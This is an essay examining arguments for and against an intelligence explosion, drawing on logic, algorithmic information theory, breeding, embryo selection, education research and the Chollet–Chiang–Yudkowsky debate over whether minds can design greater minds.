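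Von Neumann never said exactly where the threshold lies. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* reports that he was sure only that it had to do with self-reproduction, and suggests measuring it by the length of the shortest description of a machine that can reproduce. Bacteria are above such a threshold, so passing it neither requires intelligence nor guarantees that much will develop later. Von Neumann's design is a good answer to the claim that makers must always be more complex than what they make. It gives less support to Good's argument, because its improvements come from copying errors that happen to be useful, while Good's machine is supposed to design its improvements.

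### Machines that prove more than their makers

Logicians have a precise sense in which one machine can be stronger than another. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so explicit that a machine can check any proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that, for a system T₀ that includes basic arithmetic, the claim that T₀ is consistent can be written as a statement about whole numbers, usually called Con(T₀). By his second incompleteness theorem, T₀ cannot prove Con(T₀) if T₀ is consistent.

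People usually cite this theorem as a limit, but it also gives a recipe for a stronger system:

T₁ = T₀ + Con(T₀)

The new system keeps all of T₀'s axioms, so it proves everything T₀ proves, and it also proves Con(T₀), which T₀ can't. Repeating the step gives T₂ = T₁ + Con(T₁), and so on. If the axioms of T₀ are true, T₀ is consistent, so the added axiom is also true. The same reasoning applies to every later system, so each one is strictly stronger than the one before.

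Following the recipe takes no insight, because a program that has the axioms of T₀ can mechanically write out Con(T₀), add it to them and build a theorem-proving machine that uses the longer list. In *The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction* (1964), the logician John Myhill used logic of this kind to describe a machine whose descendants prove more and more theorems, with each able to prove some that its parent could not. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* counts Myhill among the people who continued von Neumann's programme.

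This is a counterexample to the claim that no machine can make a better one, at least if "better" means able to prove more. The stronger machine may also be more efficient, since Gödel noted in 1936 that some theorems the weaker system can already prove can have far shorter proofs in a stronger one. But the descendants improve in a very narrow way. Few mathematicians are held back by lacking a proof that their axioms are consistent, and one fixed program, working through T₀, T₁, T₂ and the rest in rotation, could list every theorem that any of the descendants will ever prove.

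In a 2020 paper on how AI systems might reproduce, Samuel Alexander argued that a parent that creates a child without help is always more intelligent than the child, which seems to contradict Myhill's result. His argument uses a measure of intelligence he proposed for idealised agents whose knowledge a computer could list. Alexander's parent knows that its child is truthful, whereas Myhill's machines improve because they build their successors without proof of this. T₀ cannot prove that everything T₁ proves is true, because it would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

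### Information and ability

Myhill's recipe is short and barely grows no matter how many generations follow it. This suggests another objection, that a designer can't put more information into its product than the designer itself has.

The algorithmic information in a file is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros contain very little, because a one-line program prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly contains about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record would print it. A program therefore cannot print a file with much more algorithmic information than the program has, because the program is one way of printing the file.

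More generations hardly help. Suppose that P₀ is a program that prints an improved program P₁, which prints P₂, and so on. Anyone who has P₀ and the number n can recover Pₙ by running the chain for n steps. Writing K for algorithmic information and c for a small constant,

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₀) + K(n) + c

Specifying the generation number n takes about log₂ n bits, plus a small overhead, so a million generations can add only about 20 bits, less than three letters of ordinary text. Yampolskiy cites a proof by Matt Mahoney that the algorithmic complexity of a self-improving program grows no faster than this.

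The mathematics is right, but it limits information, which is not the same as ability. A program that plays perfect chess can fit on a few pages. It needs only the rules and an instruction to follow every line of play to its end, then work backwards and choose the move that guarantees the best result. A file of a million random letters has far more algorithmic information but can't play chess.

Nobody can run the perfect program to completion. Shannon put the number of possible chess games at around 10¹²⁰, and The Spectator's *An Electronic World Champion?* (1955) called exhausting all the possibilities "out of the question". But if someone had a computer large enough, they could run the program once and record the best move in every position. The table would have more than 10⁴⁰ entries, and any machine that could look up positions in it would play perfectly and at once, while the original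 program would still be computing its first move. The table contains hardly any more algorithmic information than the program, because the program generates it, but it stores the results of an enormous amount of computation.

People have done something like this for draughts. Wiener called it an "impossible task" to choose a move by considering every possible sequence of replies. In 2007, after 18 years of work, a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and produced a program that cannot lose. The team did not have to examine every position. Yampolskiy mentions draughts to make a different point, that once a problem has an optimal solution, nobody can get better at it. Some abilities therefore have a ceiling, but we can't work out where it is from the length of the program.

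Zenil and colleagues accept the theorems about information and draw a similar distinction. The theorems set an upper limit, but a system with limited time can use only part of the information it has. A better search method or a better way of representing the data can let the system use more of it.

The ceiling also applies only to a program that runs without outside input. Coin tosses add algorithmic information, though it is useless until something like Ashby's selection sorts it. Experiments add information about the world. If a program has no data bearing on which of two new drugs works, it can't find out by reasoning alone, but it might with a trial. The information argument is therefore a serious objection to the idea of a mind improving without limit in isolation, but nobody develops AI that way.

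### Machines of a higher class

In a 2012 commentary on Chalmers's paper, the computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord argued that computability theory rules out the explosion. This theory sorts machines by the problems they could solve with unlimited time and memory. It puts all ordinary computers in one class, because a Turing machine, the idealised computer that Turing described in 1936, can solve any problem they can. A machine of a higher class could, for example, determine for every program whether it will eventually stop, which Turing proved no ordinary program can do.

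An ordinary program can't get around the limit by writing a cleverer program. If it could write one that solved the stopping problem, running the two in sequence would amount to an ordinary program that solved it, which is impossible. Bringsjord concludes that a chain starting with ordinary AI can never reach AI++. In a 2022 Mind Matters interview, *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve*, he says that the only improvement left is in speed, and that nobody admires Aristotle for working quickly.

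Chalmers replies that intelligence in the ordinary sense does not depend on computational class. If people are in the Turing class, including Einstein, then so are mice and apes. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any person is near the top of that class. Its members also differ in more than speed. A chess program that discards bad lines early has a better method than one that examines every line, although both belong to the same class.

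Bringsjord also believes that people belong to a higher class than computers, which would prevent ordinary AI from even matching them. Chalmers doubts this. He adds that if it were true, human brains would have to depend on natural processes that no computer can reproduce, and engineers might be able to use those processes too. The theorem covers only machines that work with digital inputs and outputs, so an ordinary AI that could observe and manipulate such processes might build a higher-class machine from them.

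Wiedermann (2012) reaches a similar conclusion to Bringsjord's using an infinite hierarchy of cognitive systems. He places the upper bound of human-level intelligence in a class called Σ₂, which contains problems whose difficulty grows faster than any computable function. Even exponential growth in computing power would not solve these problems, so he thinks it would not produce superintelligence either. Chalmers's first reply also works here. A system could be far better than people at physics, engineering and AI design without solving any problem that no ordinary computer can solve.

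Language models running on ordinary computers now do two things that Bringsjord gave as examples of what a machine could not do. In the interview he says that a machine could "absolutely not" turn one given sentence into a coherent 500-word story, and that it would have "no chance" with a word problem about apples and prime numbers.

Bringsjord's argument would still matter if some ability people care about lay outside the Turing class. He suggests one such ability might be inventing new axioms for infinite sets too large for the present axioms to deal with. A program can add axioms, as Myhill's machines do, but only by following a recipe. Bringsjord would have to show that mathematicians choose theirs in a way no program could match.

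## Having children, breeding and designing

Parents often have children who are more intelligent than they are, so a mind can produce a better mind without machines. This has happened for thousands of generations without starting an intelligence explosion, because the more intelligent children have no better method of having children than their parents did.

Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can readily improve it. He thinks most ways of making software are extendible but doubts that reproduction is. He remarks that having better sex would not make our babies geniuses. Couples can get better at conceiving, and good care during pregnancy protects a child's brain, but neither gives parents a way to keep raising their children's intelligence.

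### How parents differ from designers

Parents have very little control over the child they conceive, because each passes on a random half of their genes. A designer, by contrast, can change one part of a machine, leave the rest alone and see what difference it makes.

Parents can't pass on what they have learned either, except by teaching it. A mathematician's child has to learn mathematics from the beginning and needs about twenty years to catch up. An engineer, by contrast, can start from the last engineer's finished drawings, and a copied program already contains whatever the original had learned.

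Good's argument depends most on whether the maker's intelligence affects the product. Intelligent parents tend to have intelligent children, partly because of genes the parents happened to inherit, but they don't use their intelligence to plan the child's brain. If a couple studied genetics for ten years and then conceived in the usual way, their child's genes would be no better for it. An engineer who studies engines for ten years, by contrast, can build a better engine. The proportionality thesis requires the maker's ability to improve the product in this way.

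Human generations are also long, at around 25 to 30 years, whereas Samuel's draughts program needed eight to ten hours of machine time to play better than its author. Ashby's method of varying at random and keeping what works needs many trials, and few couples have more than a handful of children.

When a family produces someone as exceptional as Isaac Newton, nobody can copy him. Newton had no children, and any child of his would have inherited only half of his genes. Even a clone with all of his genes would not have had his knowledge of physics. By contrast, a developer who gets one outstanding program out of a thousand attempts can delete the other 999 and run a million copies of the good one.

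### The breeder's equation

Breeders of plants and animals get around some of these limits by choosing which individuals reproduce. They predict the result with the equation

R = h²S

Here S, the selection differential, is how far the chosen parents' average is above the population's. h², the heritability, is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences of the kind parents pass on. R, the response, is how far the children's average should be above the population's.

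Take couples who average 30 points above the mean IQ of 100, and assume a heritability of 0.5. Then

R = 0.5 × 30 = 15

The children should average 115, which is higher than most people's scores but well below their parents'. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It happens because the parents scored 130 partly through their genes and partly through their upbringing, health and luck on the day of the test, and the children inherit only the genes. The same happens below the mean, where parents who average 70 should have children who average 85.

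Individual children vary a good deal around these averages. IQ scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 points. On the simplest genetic model, about one child in seven born to the 130-point couples would still score above the parents' average. The share would be one in two for couples who average 100 and seven in ten for couples who average 85. Children outscore their parents most often when the parents are below average, which is why so many can do so without the population becoming cleverer.

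Breeding can still make progress, because regression doesn't cancel the gain. If the children who average 115 have children with one another, the grandchildren should average 115 too. To go further, the breeder has to select again. Parents selected to average 30 points above the new mean would have children who average 130, and each further round would add another 15 points. A gain of 100 points would take seven generations, or 175 years if each lasts 25 years, provided that enough heritable variation remained. Throughout that time, only the top 5 or 6 percent of each generation could have children, and someone would need the power to stop everyone else from having them.

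A population bred for intelligence would become far more intelligent, but at a constant rate. The gain in each generation depends on how strictly the breeder selects and how much the population varies, and it does not grow as the parents become more intelligent.

In his 1962 essay, Good nevertheless treated breeding as a fallback in case machine intelligence had a ceiling. He suggested that the ceiling might last only until specially bred geniuses worked on the problem, drawing on an article by R. A. McConnell about breeding people of greater genius than anyone before them. On this plan, slow selective breeding would produce the designers, who would then start the faster process of machines designing better machines.

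The plan could work if people fell just short of being able to build a better mind than their own, since slightly more able people might then manage it. But even much more able people could not overcome a limit that physics imposed on machines. The plan was also slow by Good's own standards. Children conceived when he wrote would have turned 30 in the 1990s, and he guessed that the machines would arrive in 1978.

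### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection makes reproduction partly extendible. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A company can read each embryo's DNA and add up the estimated effects of many genetic variants to get a score for height, disease risk or intelligence. The parents can choose the embryo with the best score. Each variant has a tiny effect. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, puts the effect of a typical height variant at between a tenth of a millimetre and a millimetre.

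The expected gain in IQ, compared with picking an embryo at random, is roughly

gain = 15 × √(a/2) × eₙ

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and a is the score's accuracy, the share of the variation in IQ that it predicts. The formula halves a because genetic variance among siblings is half that in the whole population. The last term, eₙ, is how far the best of n random draws is above the average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

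In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which the formula gives when a is 0.5. The table's second column shows their estimates, beside results for two lower accuracies from later work.

| Embryos | Gain if a = 0.5 (Shulman and Bostrom) | Gain if a = 0.19 | Gain if a = 0.14 |
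|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 11.6 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 15.0 | 12.9 |

Most later estimates are lower because they assume a less accurate score. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives 9 points as the upper bound for the best of ten. A 2019 study in *Cell* by Karavani and colleagues estimated about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses 0.14, a figure from a large study of siblings, as the maximum accuracy of any such score for IQ, and estimates about 6 points from ten embryos. The best score available for that analysis had an accuracy of only 0.049, for which the formula gives less than 4 points. For comparison, when someone retakes an IQ test after a month, the two results differ by 8 points on average.

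Companies are selling embryo screening anyway. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) describes Herasight, which screens embryos for IQ, height and longevity. Another company, Nucleus Genomics, announced a new model in September 2026 and advertised a difference of 14 IQ points. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the gap between the best and worst of ten embryos, and few parents would have ended up with the worst one by chance. In its white paper, the company claims a gain over an average embryo of about 7 points when parents choose from ten embryos and 5 when they choose from five.

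Nucleus's accuracy figure is 0.19, above the supposed maximum of 0.14. Part of the difference may come from a correction the company made because its test, a measure of verbal and numerical reasoning in the UK Biobank, is not very reliable. The National Advertising Division, an American industry watchdog, found that the company's evidence did not show it could identify the embryo with the highest IQ, and Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said that current evidence did not support the accuracy, safety or clinical value of such screening. Porneso adds that the scores come mostly from people of European ancestry and predict less well for everyone else. All of these estimates are based on adults, not on children whose parents selected them as embryos.

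Even so, embryo selection differs from ordinary reproduction in a way that matters for Good's argument, because the maker's intelligence now affects the result. A better geneticist can build a more accurate score, which gives a better result. But the parents can choose only among combinations of their own genes, and looking at more embryos soon adds little. Companies could also select for years of schooling, and *Science fictions* estimates that choosing among ten embryos would add about ten months. A couple would need a thousand embryos to double that gain.

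Repeated selection would get past that limit. In iterated embryo selection, which Shulman first described in 2009, a laboratory would pick the best embryos, grow eggs and sperm from their stem cells, combine these into new embryos and select again. This process could fit many generations into a fraction of one childhood. Shulman and Bostrom put the gain at under 65 IQ points for five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten, and under 130 for ten rounds. The main technical obstacle, according to the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, is deriving eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. Even if laboratories solved that, the person who developed from the final embryo would still need to grow up and study for years before designing anything.

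### Evolution as a designer

Chalmers bases his secondary argument for human-level AI on the fact that natural selection, which has no intelligence, produced people. Rejecting his premise that it did so "mechanically and nonmiraculously" would mean believing that evolution had supernatural help, relied on nonmechanical processes, or was extraordinarily lucky.

Luck is the hardest of these to rule out, because of a selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom pointed out in 2012. Suppose intelligent life arises either on one suitable planet in a thousand or on one in a billion billion. If the universe is big enough, intelligent beings will exist in both cases, and they can't infer from their own existence which rate is right. If the second is right, engineers who imitated evolution would be relying on a run of luck that almost no other planet had.

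Chalmers mentions two replies from their paper and is sympathetic to both. The self-indication assumption gives more weight to a hypothesis if it implies a larger number of intelligent beings. In the example, the first number implies a million billion times as many inhabited planets as the second, so the assumption heavily favors the first, which is a very strong conclusion about biology to draw without examining any organisms.

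The other reply does rely on them. Octopuses evolved their intelligence separately from vertebrates, and humans would exist whether or not octopuses had become intelligent. Octopus intelligence is therefore evidence, free of the selection effect, that evolution can produce at least that level of intelligence without extraordinary luck. It is weaker evidence that evolution can reach human-level intelligence without such luck, since octopuses are far below that level.

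The selection effect casts doubt only on how easy intelligence is to produce. However lucky evolution was, human brains exist, so matter can be arranged to produce human intelligence, and an unintelligent process once did it. That process had hundreds of millions of years and enormous populations. Arkady Plotnitsky, who commented on Chalmers's paper, suggested that artificial evolution might need more complexity than people could reproduce in the time Chalmers allowed. Chalmers replied that engineers don't have to repeat the history of life, and that any process that ends in an intelligent system will do.

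Evolution is a poor model for the later steps of Good's argument, though. It produced more intelligent animals, but this did not make selection a better designer. Selection worked on early humans in much the same way as it had on lizards.

### Copying a brain

Brain emulation, the close simulation of a brain, would remove several of the limits that parents face. An emulated engineer would keep her training as well as her talent, and anyone with enough computers could run a thousand copies of her. But Chalmers does not think emulation is clearly extendible. Once the simulation behaves as the brain does, making it more exact will not make it more intelligent.

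Emulation could still lead to an extendible method. Researchers could change an emulation, see whether it got better at something and restore the original if it didn't. They could also run emulations on faster hardware or in large groups. Chalmers does not count speed alone as intelligence, but an emulated researcher who did a century of work in a year might find another way to build a better mind.

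Anders Sandberg and Bostrom suggested in a report that emulation might be possible within decades. Chalmers is a little sceptical. He thinks people will more than likely be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allows another century for whatever else in the brain's structure matters to intelligence, and one more for the body and its surroundings.

### Where trained models fit

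Today's AI models resemble offspring in some ways and designs in others, because developers train them rather than specify each part. In 1962, Good thought that if ordinary programming proved insufficient, engineers might have to build a partly random network resembling a brain and train it much as people train a baby, with demonstrations and positive and negative reinforcement. Developers of large language models do roughly that, using text as the demonstrations and checked answers as the reinforcement.

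A trained model is poorly understood, as a child's brain is. To find out whether a new model can solve a certain kind of problem, an engineer usually has to test it on some. If it makes a mistake, there is no faulty line of code to correct, so engineers usually train it further, which may also change its other behaviour. In this respect developers work more like breeders than bridge builders, because they judge the finished product and adjust the process that made it.

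In most other respects, training is closer to design. Developers choose the data, the network and the scoring, and can change one without changing the others. They can try an idea on many small models before training a large one. A new model often starts from random weights and has to learn everything again, but developers can also start from an older model's weights or train the new model on the older one's answers, so what one model has learned need not be lost. They can also copy the result of a successful training run exactly.

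Training is also extendible even if no one understands the system it produces. Chalmers predicted that if machine learning produced human-level AI, people would soon be able to improve the learning algorithm or prolong the learning, and so get a better system. McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that he needs only a small extension, from human-level AI to AI more intelligent than any person, and that his argument for going further does not rely on extendible methods.

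That answer defends the argument, but it also limits what the success of training can prove. A company that gets a better model by buying ten times as many chips has extended its method without using the previous model's intelligence. The chain Good described would continue only if the better model could improve the training procedure in ways that its makers could not.

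## Why people have not made themselves smarter

If intelligence helped people create more intelligence, there should be some sign of it by now. The most intelligent people have always had reasons to want smarter pupils, colleagues and children, yet none of them has started a chain of improvements like the one Good described. Two well-known essays cite this record as evidence against an intelligence explosion.

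In "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that one person cannot design an intelligence greater than their own in a single lifetime, because billions of people have lived and none has done it.

In an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, Chollet says that intelligence comes from a brain, a body and an environment together, so if only the brain improves, something else soon becomes the bottleneck. In his essay, he imagines a gifted person born 10,000 years ago, who would probably have spoken one language with fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. He thinks many people today may be as gifted as Einstein was as a patent clerk but never meet the right problem at the right time.

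In a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, Ted Chiang describes the intelligence explosion as a series of increases in IQ. Someone with an IQ of 300 works out how to raise a person from 300 to 350, who then works out how to reach 400. If intelligence worked like this, Chiang argues, increases at lower IQs should be easier, but people with IQs of 160 have not managed to raise anyone from 70 to 100. Perhaps nobody below 300 can raise intelligence at all. Even then, a person at 300 might at best be able to raise everyone else to 200, which would be a wonderful achievement but would end the process.

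That last case resembles the alien machine that could build nothing as intelligent as itself. By Chalmers's reasoning, it can happen only if the person with an IQ of 300 came about by luck rather than because people with IQs of 160 worked out how to produce her. So Chiang's argument depends mostly on the lower IQ levels, where he says people have had no success.

One reply, *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, objects that jumps of 50 points make self-improvement look harder than it is, because 50 steps of one point would achieve the same gain. This works only if all 50 steps are possible. It also doesn't explain why people have failed to take the first step, if they have in fact failed.

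### What has raised people's scores

Schooling raises IQ scores. In 2018 the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 142 estimates from 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people. An extra year of education added about 1 to 5 points, according to the summary in *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease*.

The size of the gain depends on the stage of education and the design of the study. Some studies compare children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but differ by a year of schooling. These studies found a gain of 5.23 points. An extra year of basic education gave 2.06 points, and an extra year of higher education gave 1.20. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* questions the figure for higher education. Studies of higher education compare people who had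 the same score when they were younger, but a single test measures ability imperfectly, so those who went to university may have been more able all along.

A school reform in Norway provided a cleaner test of whether schooling raises IQ. Between 1955 and 1972, the country raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and different areas made the change at different times, more or less at random. Researchers compared the IQ scores of over 100,000 men tested at 19, when they entered military service. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports that each extra year of school raised scores by 3.7 points on average.

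A higher test score may not mean better reasoning. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* notes that schools mainly teach knowledge and specific skills. They might also improve reasoning by demanding more of it than a job would, but some of the gain in scores could come from better test-taking strategies.

Iodine can make a larger difference to IQ than a year of school. The body needs it to make thyroid hormone, and a fetus's brain does not develop normally without enough of that hormone. In 1994 Nico Bleichrodt and Marise Born pooled studies of places where the diet lacked iodine and found an average gap of 13.5 IQ points between people who had too little and those who had enough. In a 2013 review limited to children five and under, Bougma and colleagues estimated the loss at roughly 7 to 10 points.

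Treating babies born without a working thyroid gland comes close to being a counterexample to Chiang's claim. Without treatment, many would grow up with severe intellectual disability. If doctors start giving them thyroid hormone within a few weeks of birth, most develop an IQ in the normal range. Chiang could fairly answer that the treatment only prevents a loss, and that the same tablets would not make a healthy child smarter.

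Average IQ scores also rose by roughly three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century. *Pervasiveness of the IQ Rise* found a gain of 2.29 points a decade between 1971 and 2007 on a test of crystallised intelligence, meaning acquired knowledge such as vocabulary. At three points a decade, a person who was average in 1920 would score about 70 by the standards of 2020, which is near the threshold for intellectual disability. But most adults in 1920 did not have an intellectual disability, which suggests that part of the rise reflects familiarity with the kind of abstract questions used in the tests. Nobody planned the rise, and in Norway scores fell among men born after the mid-1970s.

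Chiang adds that people have not even managed to increase the intelligence of animals. In 1999 Ya-Ping Tang and colleagues came close with mice. They targeted the NMDA receptor, a protein that helps strengthen the connection between two brain cells when both are active. One of its components, NR2B, keeps the receptor open longer, but brains make less of it after youth. The team gave mice extra copies of the NR2B gene so that their forebrains kept producing plenty of it in adulthood. These mice remembered objects longer than ordinary mice and needed less practice to find a platform hidden under water. They also developed a stronger fear of a place where they had received a shock, and lost that fear faster once the shocks stopped. However, a later study found that they reacted more to lasting pain.

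### Whether the gains lead to further gains

These gains would be recursive only if people used them to find better ways of raising intelligence, and here Chiang's case is much stronger.

Schooling does involve a feedback loop. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease* used genetic differences between people as a natural experiment, and found that education raises intelligence and that intelligence also leads people to stay in education, with effects of similar size. An extra 3.6 years of schooling, which is one standard deviation, raised intelligence by 0.57 of a standard deviation. Suppose, crudely, that the effect in the other direction is also 0.57. A gain that goes once round the loop then comes back at 0.57² ≈ 0.32 of its size, and all the rounds together multiply the original gain by

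1 / (1 − 0.32) ≈ 1.5

So a gain of 10 points would grow to about 15 and stop there. Even this loop only gives people more of the same schooling, without improving the schools.

Education also doesn't seem to make people much better at learning. *Does higher education hone cognitive functioning and learning efficacy?* found that highly educated people gained slightly more from practice than others, but education accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in how much people improved.

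Iodine stops helping once a person has enough of it. Tang's mice learned faster but could not use this to breed or engineer cleverer mice, and altering them did not make the scientists any cleverer. A healthier and better educated population may well produce more scientists, some of whom may find new ways to raise intelligence, but this is slow, and the reversal in Norway is no evidence that it is happening.

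People have therefore made the first small gains in intelligence that Chiang says nobody has made, but he is right that nobody has used such gains to make larger ones. Most of these methods bring people closer to the level that a healthy, educated person reaches anyway, and can barely be extended beyond it. Embryo selection could go further, but each round of ordinary selection takes a human generation.

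### The "no free lunch" theorem

Chollet also has a mathematical reason for doubting that there is a general intelligence to improve. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. He concludes that intelligence only makes sense in relation to a particular kind of problem. Octopuses and people, for example, are each good at the problems of their own way of life.

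A coin shows why the theorem is true. Suppose someone tosses it three times, and all eight sequences of heads and tails are equally likely. After two heads, only HHH and HHT remain, so the third toss is equally likely to be heads or tails. The same is true after any other pair of tosses, so every rule for predicting the third toss from the first two, however clever, is right half the time.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He accepts the theorem but denies that it describes the real world, where processes have patterns. A thousand heads in a row would be a very good reason to expect another, though they would be no reason at all if every sequence were equally likely.

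He illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession, a method for predicting a coin that may be biased. Let θ be the coin's long-run frequency of heads, and assume that before any tosses every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After M heads and N tails, averaging over the values of θ according to how well each fits the tosses gives

P(next toss is heads) = ∫θ^(M+1)(1−θ)^N dθ / ∫θ^M(1−θ)^N dθ = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

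where both integrals run from 0 to 1. With no tosses yet, the rule gives 1/2. After four heads and no tails it gives 5/6, so it still allows a one in six chance of tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails it gives 151/227, or about two thirds.

A rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 is perfect from the first toss if the coin lands heads 73 percent of the time, and Laplace's rule does almost as well after a few hundred tosses. If the coin lands heads 7 percent of the time, the fixed rule stays badly wrong while Laplace's rule adapts. Laplace's rule is more general in the sense that it does well in more possible worlds.

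A person is more general than Laplace's rule. If a coin keeps repeating the pattern HTTHTTHTT, Laplace's rule settles towards a one in three chance of heads on every toss, but a person soon sees the pattern and predicts each toss correctly. Yudkowsky ranks Solomonoff induction above people. It is an ideal method that considers every pattern a computer program could generate and favours the shorter programs. Each gain in generality makes a method do slightly worse in some worlds.

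This answers the argument from the theorem. It doesn't show how far a real machine could surpass people, because no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction.

Chollet could fall back on the more modest claim that any mind needs experience of its own surroundings. He doubts that a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus would survive more than a few days, and notes that children who grow up without human company never fully acquire language. Yudkowsky replies that people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, much as they learn to drive. Human babies nearly always have people around them, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could develop alone. The example of isolated children therefore doesn't show that a designed mind would need the same kind of company.

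He also separates needing some experience from needing a great deal. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, started with only the rules of the board game Go, played against itself, and in three days surpassed the best human players, who had many centuries of accumulated knowledge to draw on. This shows how little a machine may need from human culture, but Go is an unusually convenient case because its rules are exact and a computer can play millions of games, each with a certain winner. A machine learning which drugs work would have to wait to see whether patients recovered.

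### What a record of failure can show

Laplace's rule also helps us judge Chollet's claim about billions of brains. If n attempts have all failed, the rule puts the next attempt's chance of success at 1/(n + 2). If we count ten billion human lives as ten billion failed attempts to design a greater intelligence, the next person's chance of success is about one in ten billion.

But the same reasoning would count against every invention before someone made it. In 1902 someone could have applied it to powered aeroplanes, and the Wright brothers flew one the next year. Almost none of the people who had lived before then had tried to build one. The rule also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but the Wrights had a light petrol engine, which nobody had in 1802.

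A record of failure is better evidence when many competent people have tried with suitable tools. By that standard, the poor results of attempts to make healthy adults more intelligent are some evidence that intelligence is hard to raise. The billions of people who lived before computers had no way to try designing a better mind in software, so the fact that they never did it is very little evidence about whether anyone can.

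Chollet also argues from exceptional people. He says that if the brain were what mattered, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems everyone else thought unsolvable and gain extraordinary power, but they don't. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied with three names: "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence, and mentions William James Sidis, a celebrated child prodigy whose later life was rather sad.

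Yudkowsky's main reply is that people differ too little from one another for the comparison to work. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster. It could not have contained much new machinery either, because of how genes mix. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes, and half the population had each one. Only about one person in a thousand (2¹⁰) would have all ten, so natural selection would rarely have a chance to favour the combination. Complex abilities therefore tend to be shared by the whole species or absent from it.

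Yudkowsky's comparison shows that the smartest members of a species don't necessarily mark the limits of intelligence. Even the smartest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but humans, who are also primates, have reached the Moon. This doesn't show that a similar step beyond human intelligence is possible, or that people could design it.

### What constrains people and not software

To become smarter step by step, as Chiang describes, a person would need to change their brain, and nobody has a precise way of doing that. A reader commenting at Econlib (2013) gave this as the reason clever people do not make themselves cleverer, while a machine with access to its own source code might. Surgeons can remove tissue and drugs can alter the whole brain at once, but no instrument can measure the strengths of trillions of connections and reset chosen ones.

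People can read their DNA, which is a kind of source code. Yampolskiy remarks in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that this has not helped them much, because they don't understand how DNA produces their intelligence. DNA also has much of its effect on the brain while the brain is growing, so even a perfect edit might come too late to help an adult.

Experiments on people are also slow. The Norwegian researchers could measure the effect of a change in schooling only when the pupils reached 19. Ten successive improvements that each required a child to grow up would take about two centuries. A developer who could test each change to a small model in a week would finish ten in ten weeks, although testing the largest models takes longer and is expensive.

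No one can make a backup of a child before an experiment, and ethics committees would rightly reject most of the experiments that AI developers routinely run on their systems. People also can't directly pool what they learn, whereas copies of the same AI system can, as Genewein and colleagues point out.

Brain size is also limited. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and an adult's brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. A computer can fill a building and draw as much power as a town. But Good worried in 1962 that a very large brain might be impossible to organise, and that worry applies to computers too. Chollet similarly expects a brain with smarter parts to have more trouble coordinating them. Yudkowsky asks why the same difficulty did not stop people from becoming much smarter than chimpanzees.

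People also have only one lifetime. A scientist may work for 40 years, and then most of what she knows dies with her.

These limits would stop people from improving themselves even if they were intelligent enough to design something better. Their failure to do so is therefore only weak evidence that software could not improve itself. It is not evidence that software could, because being able to edit a system a thousand times a day helps only someone who can find a change worth making.

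### Civilisation as the thing that improves

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is. Chollet answers that it is civilisation, in which people use their books, instruments and computers to make better ones. Chiang agrees that the improvement happens at "the level of human civilization as a whole", a phrase that *Until Its Time Comes* quotes with approval. Chiang's example is Isaac Newton, who did not make himself smarter by inventing calculus. Calculus let him solve some new problems, but later mathematicians gained more from it because they could also build on it.

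In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas extend this view to the whole history of intelligence. They argue that earlier leaps came from new ways of combining minds, such as language and writing, rather than from better individual brains. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the economy, so in their view the system was functionally more intelligent than he was. They expect the next leap to come the same way, from billions of people working with even more AI agents.

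Chollet accepts that recursive improvement has gone on for thousands of years, and that civilisation may eventually build artificial brains more intelligent than a single human being. He denies only that such a machine could then build a better one, saying that it could do so "no more than any of us can".

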